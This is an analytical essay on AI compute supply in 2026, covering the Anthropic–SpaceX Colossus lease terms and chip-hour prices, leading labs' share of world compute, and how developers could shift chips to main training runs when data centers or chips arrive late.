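### The Anthropic–SpaceX deal

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, and its two Colossus data centers in Memphis. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic expected to have this capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month.

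The announcement gave no price, but SpaceX disclosed it two weeks later as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The deal had also grown to about 325,000 chips across both sites, according to SpaceX's June filing. The extra capacity was at Colossus 2, where Anthropic planned to add GB200 chips throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

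Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to its newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The June filing confirms that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. SpaceX described the deal to investors as a way to earn money from unused capacity. A rival is most likely to have an old site to lease once its new one has opened, so such whole sites will be scarcest when everyone's new sites are late.

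Anthropic said it wanted the capacity for its customers. On the day of the announcement, it doubled paying subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool. It also raised the limits for companies that use its Opus models in their own software.

Capacity for customers can still help training if it takes over work from chips that are better placed for a training run. Anthropic is well equipped to make this switch, having spent years building software that assigns work to different clouds and types of chip, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But there is no public evidence that the deal freed many chips. Anthropic raised its usage limits, so much of the new capacity went to additional customer use, and demand has continued to exceed supply. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the analyst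 Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

### A lease shorter than a training run

In May, Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease. Neither side could give notice for the first three months, and after that either could leave with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings and finds that they later extended and enlarged the deal.

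| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion from December |
| Maximum total | nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Number of chips | about 325,000 | not public |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Earliest end | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

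The new terms still don't cover a frontier training run of typical length. A 7.5-month run that started at the beginning of December 2026 would end in mid-July 2027, but SpaceX could take back part of the capacity in early April and the rest by the end of May. Anthropic could save the model's state and continue elsewhere, but only if it had a similar amount of unused capacity there and software that worked on those chips. A short lease is therefore much safer for serving customers than for a main training run.

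SpaceX might well want the chips back, since it competes with Anthropic. It said in its filing that the structure of the deal lets it reclaim the capacity for its own projects. It also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for the chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a similar problem with its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI themselves and could put their own needs first.

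### What rented chips cost

The June terms are specific enough for a rough price. With 325,000 chips and an average of 730 hours in a month,

$1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $5.30 per chip-hour.

This price also covers the building, electricity, storage and networking. It is an average over chips of very different speeds, because Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s. A price per H100-equivalent is more useful but less certain. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the deal's other 105,000 or so chips were all GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the deal covered roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents at about $3 an hour each. The October terms can't be converted this way because the number of chips is unknown.

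Google also rents from SpaceX. Since October, it has paid the full rate of $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, more than twice Anthropic's price in June. Newer chips may explain much of the difference. If they are as fast as GB200s, Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, still around 50% more than Anthropic did.

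Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had also risen across the market, by about 30% that year, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

At the June price, a year's rent is about $46,000 per chip, between the mid-2025 purchase prices of an H100 ($31,000) and a GB200 ($54,000). After about a year, a developer has paid roughly what the chips would have cost to buy, although a buyer would also need a building and power. Renting at this price makes sense for a gap of several months but is an expensive way to run a permanent fleet.

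*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. That amount is equal to about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. Compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, and the company blamed an operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term compute and a charge for matching donations. It intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

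SpaceX very probably supplied the short-term compute, though the filing doesn't name the supplier. SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a single customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic could afford this because its revenue had grown to $17 billion a quarter, and a smaller developer with a late site could not outbid it.

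### How much of the world's compute do the leaders use?

Renting moves chips between companies without adding to the world's supply. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceX gave up the same number. If some of the chips had been idle, the deal increased the total amount of computing done, but putting idle chips to work is a one-time gain. Renting can therefore make up for one developer's delay, but not for a delay that affects all developers, unless they take chips from the rest of the economy.

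The rest of the economy had a lot of chips at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go into operation, which leaves around 16 million running.

| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | at least 1 million | at least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |
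| Google's and Meta's frontier labs | about 2.4 million | about 15% |
| Everyone else | about 10 million | over 60% |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain. The two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it to recommend videos and advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's first guess is that each company's lab uses about half of the company's compute. If chips take two quarters to start running, only 12 million were running, and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rises from about 20% to about 30%. Epoch AI is confident only that the five developers together probably had less than half of the total.

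The largest developers are increasing their share. OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what happens if this continues. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is then

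share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

If the two companies' combined share of the world's AI chips grows by a third each year, it doubles in 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and reaches 80% within five years. After 5.6 years the two companies would be using every AI chip in the world, so the trend has to end before then.

If more developers grow at this pace, the break comes sooner. If the five leaders had 40% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, they would reach 80% in the spring of 2028 and 100% in early 2029. The timing also depends on how fast the world's stock grows. If it grew 2.5 times a year, as quarterly chip sales have, the leaders' share would double in about 18 months.

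In practice the leaders will find it hard to take even half of the others' capacity, because cloud customers have already reserved much of it under long contracts. Once the leaders can no longer increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry to roughly triple its spending every year, if performance per dollar continues to improve 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of spending in 2027 and considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. It expects compute growth to slow rather than stop suddenly, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

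### When the rented site is late

Some neoclouds, which are often suggested as a backup for late data centers, are further behind than their customers. Nscale had 25,000 active chips, about 5% of the 461,000 in its plans, and its site at Glomfjord in Norway was six months late as of October.

Nscale's customers have become cautious. Microsoft withdrew as the main tenant of Nscale's planned data center in Essex, where the grid connection is delayed, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). In November Microsoft also turned down an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, according to a Reuters report based on one unnamed source and relayed in *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (ServerNews, 2026).

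Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth up to $44.6 billion, but in mid-November Nscale still had to find the financing for it. At the end of October, Dina (2026) reported in *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of the debt, and that Anthropic can leave the contract if Nscale misses a deadline for securing the money. Another neocloud, Lambda, missed a deadline for securing the lease on a building, which gives Anthropic the right to cancel a $34.9 billion contract.

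Most of the spending under these contracts falls in later years. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895 billion of commitments. About $214 billion of this, or 24%, is for arrangements that someone can still cancel or that depend on a supplier finding money, facilities or permits. Such arrangements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay in the year to September 2027. If they all failed, Anthropic would lose little compute in 2027 but could lose a great deal from 2028 on.

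Neoclouds may also find it harder to raise money for new sites. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds and has other income from rockets and satellites. But bond yields partly support his claim. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% in November, a rate investors usually demand only when they see a serious risk of default. That month, Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds, and would commit only once they had their own financing and operating capacity.

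### Does new supply follow demand?

One objection is that the stock of chips can grow. If developers offer high enough rents, someone will build more data centers to collect them. Renting would then help pay for future capacity as well as move existing chips between users.

SpaceX is the best example. Its AI unit had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and invested $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Its agreement with Google set a September 30 deadline for delivering the chips, with a reduced fee until then, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that SpaceX had not yet installed them when it signed. The deadline makes this inference fairly convincing. The reduced fee alone would be weak evidence, since Anthropic also paid less at first for a site that was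 already running.

Whether such construction helps in a shared delay depends on what is late. If the industry is short of chips, SpaceX can add capacity only by buying chips that another company would otherwise have bought. Higher prices might persuade manufacturers to expand, but a six-month delay would end long before new production lines for chips and memory were finished.

If the industry is short of buildings and power, the chips may already exist but have nowhere to run, so a company that can prepare a site in 91 days adds real capacity. The possible gain is limited, though. Assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Running them all at once would have raised the operating stock by 25%, enough to cover a shared site delay of about 2.1 months. Even that is an upper limit, because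 chips always take some time to ship and install.

Supply therefore follows demand, but mostly too slowly to make up for a delay that has already happened. If lenders keep avoiding neoclouds, more of the rental capacity will have to come from companies with large businesses outside AI data centers, such as SpaceX, Google and Amazon, which all have their own AI models to train.

### How much delay rented capacity absorbs

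A single developer's gain is its capacity with the rented chips divided by its capacity without them. The first three rows of the table assume a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. They also assume that the developer devotes the same share of its fleet to the main run as before. The other rows assume that the five leading developers start with 40% of the world's compute.

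| Who rents | Gain | Slack for a late site | Slack for a late chip generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, all of Colossus 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 months | 6.7 months |
| One developer, the whole deal as of June | 1.57 | 4.2 months | 11.5 months |
| One developer, as much as it already has | 2.0 | 6.5 months | 17.7 months |
| All five leaders, from each other | 1.0 | none | none |
| All five leaders, raising their share to 50% | 1.25 | 2.1 months | 5.7 months |

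Anthropic probably gained less than the second row shows, because its fleet had grown by May. If the fleet had been growing fourfold a year, it would have reached about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then, and the slack would be 2.9 months instead of 4.2.

A developer can also get much more out of a rented site by using all the capacity it frees for training. Suppose the main run normally uses a quarter of a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents. If 300,000 rented H100-equivalents take over customers' requests and free the same amount of capacity next to the training cluster, the run has 2.2 times as much compute, enough to offset a site delay of 7.4 months. At June's prices, the rental would cost $7.5 billion for six months. If a developer has that much money, finds a rival willing to rent to it and doesn't need the site for long, a delay of about half a year need not affect the main run.

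The leaders as a group have much less room to rent more capacity. To raise their combined share from 40% to 50% at the end of 2025, they would have needed another 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of Colossus 1, and would have had to take them from customers who already had contracts. Doubling their share to 80% would in theory cover a shared site delay of 6.5 months. But they need the same doubling to keep growing fourfold a year until 2028 while the world's stock triples each year. If they use that doubling to cover a delay, their growth will fall to the world's rate more than two years earlier.

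## Can chips already in use be turned over to the main run?

Even during its main training run, a developer uses most of its chips to run experiments, generate training data or serve customers. If it is short of new hardware, it can move some of these chips to the main run without waiting for a supplier, a lender or a rival. Developers can do this even when all of them are short at once and renting helps little, but they give up the work those chips were doing.

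### How developers divide their compute

Developers' accounts usually separate research and development (R&D) from serving customers. R&D includes the main run, but also smaller trial runs that test ideas, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that are never released.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come mostly from press reports of internal documents. Epoch AI used these reports to estimate OpenAI's 2024 split, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving. The newest split comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock sale, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

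| Developer and period | Compute spending | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than a third |

R&D also includes some work that resembles serving customers, such as running coding agents for researchers. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

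### How much goes to final training runs

Final training runs, which directly produce released models, use a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
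|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

To get these shares, Epoch AI matched each period's spending with the models released about a quarter later. It then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilization) × price of chip time

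Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 at 25% utilization takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI allowed for utilization of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same model could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The shares are therefore rough, and MiniMax's is especially uncertain because it includes a video model whose training cost is hard to estimate. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

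Epoch AI suggests that developers behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. OpenAI's R&D figure is partly an assumption, because the company spread $1 billion a year of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it meant three, the share for final runs would be 8%.

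### The share during a run

A training run's share of yearly spending understates the share of a developer's chips it uses while it lasts. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, when OpenAI had around 210,000 H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of that year. A cluster of 63,000 H100s, the middle of the range, would have been 30% of the fleet, and the full range is 19% to 48%. A developer using that much of its fleet for one run has far fewer chips left to add than the 9.6% share of spending suggests.

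The main run's share seems to have fallen since then. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI expected its R&D compute spending to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-6 Astra's chips were Blackwells, they amounted to at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the fleet then doubled by mid-2026, in line with its earlier growth, the share is 7%. Both percentages are minimums, but a tenth is a reasonable guess for a recent frontier run.

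### The size of the reserve

If the main run uses a tenth of the developer's chips, moving another tenth to it doubles its compute. In general, if the run starts with a share s of the fleet and the developer adds a share x,

gain = 1 + x/s.

The table shows the effect of moving a tenth of the fleet to the main run from different starting points, assuming, as before, that hardware grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and speed per chip by a factor of 1.6.

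| Main run's share at the start | Gain | Slack for a late site | Slack for a late chip generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (low estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | 2.4 | 8.3 months | 22.7 months |
| 10% | 2.0 | 6.5 months | 17.7 months |
| 30% (middle estimate for GPT-4.5) | 1.33 | 2.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 50% (high estimate for GPT-4.5) | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |

The developer can return the chips to their old work once the late hardware arrives, and move them again during the next delay. It loses this reserve only if it makes the main run's larger share of chips permanent.

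The harm done by moving chips to the main run depends on what they were being used for. Suppose a developer has OpenAI's 2025 split, with half its fleet serving customers, a tenth on the main run and the other 40% on the rest of R&D. Moving a tenth of the fleet to the main run would cut the rest of R&D by a quarter if the chips came from there, or serving capacity by a fifth if they came from customers.

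### Which chips can be moved

Chips at the same site as the main run are the easiest to reassign to it. GPT-6 Astra's chips amount to about a quarter of what Abilene has now, so OpenAI could double a run of that size by giving it half the site, without linking to other sites. Chips used for experiments are probably suitable, because larger experiments need the same fast connections as the main run.

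Chips that serve customers are often in the wrong place for the main run because they are spread over many regions. Some of them are also outside the developer's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Chips used this way made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

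Other chips are the wrong kind for the main run. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes 0.87 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes of parameters. The arithmetic for 100 users at once takes less than a tenth of that time, so fast memory matters more than fast arithmetic for writing replies.

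OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, exclusively for answering customers' requests. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found that on several leading open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. Jalapeño is probably a poor choice for a main training run, which also has to store gradients and exchange them across thousands of chips. It can still help indirectly, because each Jalapeño that takes over customers' requests frees an Nvidia chip for other work.

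Chips that serve customers could also do part of the main run's work. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing the attempts is much like serving customers, and sending the text needs little bandwidth, so distant chips could do it while the connected cluster updates the model. The cluster would have to send them the updated parameters from time to time. This would help most in runs with a lot of reinforcement learning and hardly at all in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage.

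### The cost of fewer experiments

Experiments produce better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of training compute. If a developer cuts its experiments by a quarter for six months and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it loses a month and a half of progress. At the rate assumed earlier, a threefold improvement each year, that leaves effective compute about 13% lower than it would have been.

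Most of this loss would affect the next model, because a developer largely settles the main run's algorithm before the run starts. Doubling compute now for 13% less later is a worse trade than it looks, because the developer uses the extra compute only once, while the lost progress sets back every later model until research catches up.

Progress might slow by less than a quarter, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Experiments also lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting than training runs do, so the same chips should perform more operations in the main run than they did in experiments.

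However, some experiments have to be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the advantage of the most important innovations grew with scale, so a developer that cuts its large experiments could miss one. Trial runs done just before a main run are the worst to cut, because a mistake they would have caught could waste months on the whole cluster. Cutting experiments is safer after the main run has begun.

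### The cost of fewer chips for customers

Taking chips from customers reduces revenue right away. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent on serving brought in at least $5.40. In that case, moving a tenth of its total compute from customers to training would have cut serving by 30% or more and, at average revenue per chip, lost Anthropic about $4.9 billion in six months.

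The real loss would be smaller, because a developer can turn away its least profitable users first or move people to a smaller model. But renting is usually still the better choice, because short-term compute would have to cost more than five times the normal price to exceed the revenue from an average serving chip. This helps explain why Anthropic rented Colossus 1 at a premium instead of giving its customers less compute.

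The loss is also larger when customers already want more than the developer can supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second if they served Kimi K2.6 and each request had 8,000 input tokens. They could produce only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000 input tokens, which are more typical of AI agents working through long tasks. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 benchmark runs with a closely related model.

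Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year. Even if all requests were short, a fivefold surplus of capacity would run out in about 18 months, in the middle of 2027. For long requests, the high estimate of demand was already eight times capacity.

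These are loose estimates. Much of the measured demand is for models smaller than Kimi K2.6, and the range for demand is based partly on a scenario in which software engineers everywhere use AI as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. Capacity has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected. In November, it found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6 times in a year, which is still less than half the growth rate it estimated for demand.

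Developers' behavior is better evidence of a shortage. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* lists several signs from early 2026. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute, and OpenAI dropped its video-generation model. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. The blogger Alderson pointed to Claude's website, which was fully available 98.9% of the time over 30 days, leaving about eight hours when it wasn't. That is weaker evidence, since software faults also cause outages.

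A developer deciding where to put its chips during a delay should assume that customers will be waiting. In November, most companies using Claude reported that limits had slowed or blocked their work. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, had called the shortage transitory in July, because a trillion dollars or more of data centers is on the way and the sudden demand came almost entirely from software development. He may be right over several years, but late data centers would postpone the relief he expects.

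Lost revenue can also mean less training compute later. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. That money, and the investment it attracts, pays for the next chips and sites. Anthropic was already giving up some revenue for research in the first half of 2026, when it limited its customers' use while spending most of its compute on R&D. This suggests that developers lean toward research when they have to choose. I expect most chips for an enlarged main run to come from other research, at least at first.

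### Getting more out of each chip

Higher utilization would give the main run more compute without taking chips from other work, but there isn't much left to gain. Typical values run from the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assumed to the 54% of the H100 benchmark, and the practical ceiling is probably not much higher. Even in serving, chips in Epoch AI's calibrated model reach only 65% of their peak speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and training adds constant communication between chips.

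Raising utilization from 40% to 54% multiplies compute by 1.35, enough to offset a site delay of 2.8 months. A developer already at 50% would gain only a factor of 1.08, enough to offset about three weeks. Utilization has also been rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, so the compute trend already includes part of this gain.

Utilization has more room to improve in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed it was only 5% to 20% there, because the model spends much of the time writing text. Suppose a run spends half its chip time on pre-training at 40% utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10%. Doubling the reinforcement learning figure to 20% would raise the average from 25% to 30%. That increase, a factor of 1.2, is enough to make up for a site delay of 1.7 months.

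## Did training compute keep growing while hardware was late?

The largest training runs should fall below the compute trend during a hardware delay and catch up once the hardware arrives, unless developers can make up for the delay with longer runs, older chips and the other options. Two recent delays offer a test. By August 2025 nobody had completed a large training run on Blackwell racks, so developers that had planned to use them were at least five months behind. In 2026, many data centers and some deliveries of Rubin chips have been delayed.

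The dip in training compute would be small even if developers substituted nothing for the late hardware. The table uses assumed delays of five months for Blackwell and two to four months for the 2026 sites. The last column shows how long the compute trend takes to grow by the same factor.

| Delay | Shortfall without substitution | Equivalent growth on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, average over a developer's fleet | 1.2 | 1.5 months |
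| Blackwell, main run planned entirely on new chips | 2.3 | 6.1 months |
| Late sites in 2026 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 3.4 months |

Late hardware would look much like a company releasing its model one to three months behind schedule, unless the company had planned its main training run entirely on Blackwell chips.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and grades the quality of each estimate. The table lists some of the largest estimates from each period, plus one for Grok 4 from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

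| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of estimate | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low precision | A100 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | low precision | Google TPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | high precision | H100 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high precision | H100 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low precision | H100 |
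| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | not public |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | scaled up from Grok 3 | probably Hopper |

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 trained on the older Hopper chips, and Grok 4 very probably did too. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 30,000 GB200s in September 2025. The Hopper chips alone could have done the work in 51 days.

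Grok 3's training compute was almost exactly on the trend of fivefold yearly growth from GPT-4, which gives 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025. This is weaker evidence for substitution than it seems, because few developers could have released a Blackwell-trained model that early even if the chips had arrived on schedule. They would have needed a few months to set up a cluster and several more to train on it. The delay would mainly have affected models due from about mid-2025.

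The largest gap came earlier, in December 2024, when the largest known model was still the year-old Gemini Ultra, trained with about an eighth of the compute expected from the trend. xAI closed the gap two months later with a run on H100s. The largest run can therefore fall far below the trend for reasons other than late chips.

Grok 4 is the only run consistent with a dip in training compute below the trend. Extrapolated from GPT-4, the trend reached 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, 1.8 times the estimate for Grok 4. Extrapolated from Gemini Ultra, it reached 1.3 times the estimate. Both ratios are in the range expected without substitution.

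The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, though. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires 56% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, and utilization in that stage is usually low. At 40% overall utilization, Grok 4 would have taken only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 3. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could also explain the 56% figure.

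GPT-4.5's training compute is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores at three times GPT-4's. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates ten times, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher figure is more plausible because Epoch AI's own estimate of the hardware, at least 40,000 H100s for at least 90 days, implies at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization.

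### Runs since Grok 4

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The page was partly out of date, since it also listed New Carlisle as the largest data center after other sites had passed it. But no later run in Epoch AI's published data has a higher compute estimate than Grok 4.

Taken at face value, this would be a large dip. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 gives 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2026, nearly ten times Grok 4's training compute. Late sites could explain a gap that large only if they were about 21 months behind schedule, yet the record for a single site has grown about fivefold since Grok 4 came out. Most of the apparent gap must come from missing estimates, or from developers using less of their hardware for the main training run.

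A speculative estimate for GPT-6 Astra assumes that its 100,000 or more chips were Blackwells running at 40% utilization. A four-month run would then have used at least 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a 7.5-month run at least 2.0 × 10²⁷. Either would be well above Grok 4's training compute, but the growth trend extended from Grok 4 had reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by early November. To match it, OpenAI would have needed about 200,000 Blackwells for 7.5 months or 400,000 for four months. Astra could therefore be on trend or below it by a factor of up to four.

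### OpenAI's capacity

Total computing capacity is easier to track than individual training runs. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published several years of data center power figures, which Epoch AI converted into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled in both years. Its computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, so growth did not slow in the year Blackwell was late. However, Epoch AI explains that the conversion from power to computing capacity assumes a certain mix of chips, so it can't show how many older chips OpenAI bought instead of Blackwells. The 90% interval for 2025 is also wide, from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

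A delay of a few months can also be invisible in year-end figures. Microsoft expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 GB200s ready for OpenAI by early 2025. Those chips would have added about 150,000 H100-equivalents, well over a third of OpenAI's capacity at the time. If they arrived in the summer instead, OpenAI was well short of its plans for months, but the total for December 2025 would be the same.

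### World chip sales

Quarterly sales give a finer picture. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 | Blackwell | All other chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Q3 2024 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Q4 2024 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.90 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 2.72 |
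| Q2 2025 | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.17 | 3.05 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.13 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 3.89 |

Nvidia's total chip sales rose in every quarter. H100 and H200 sales peaked in the third quarter of 2024, just after news of Blackwell's delay broke, and were 23% higher in the second half of the year than in the first. We would expect this if buyers took older chips while they waited. But demand for the older chips was already rising, and nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold if Blackwell had been on time.

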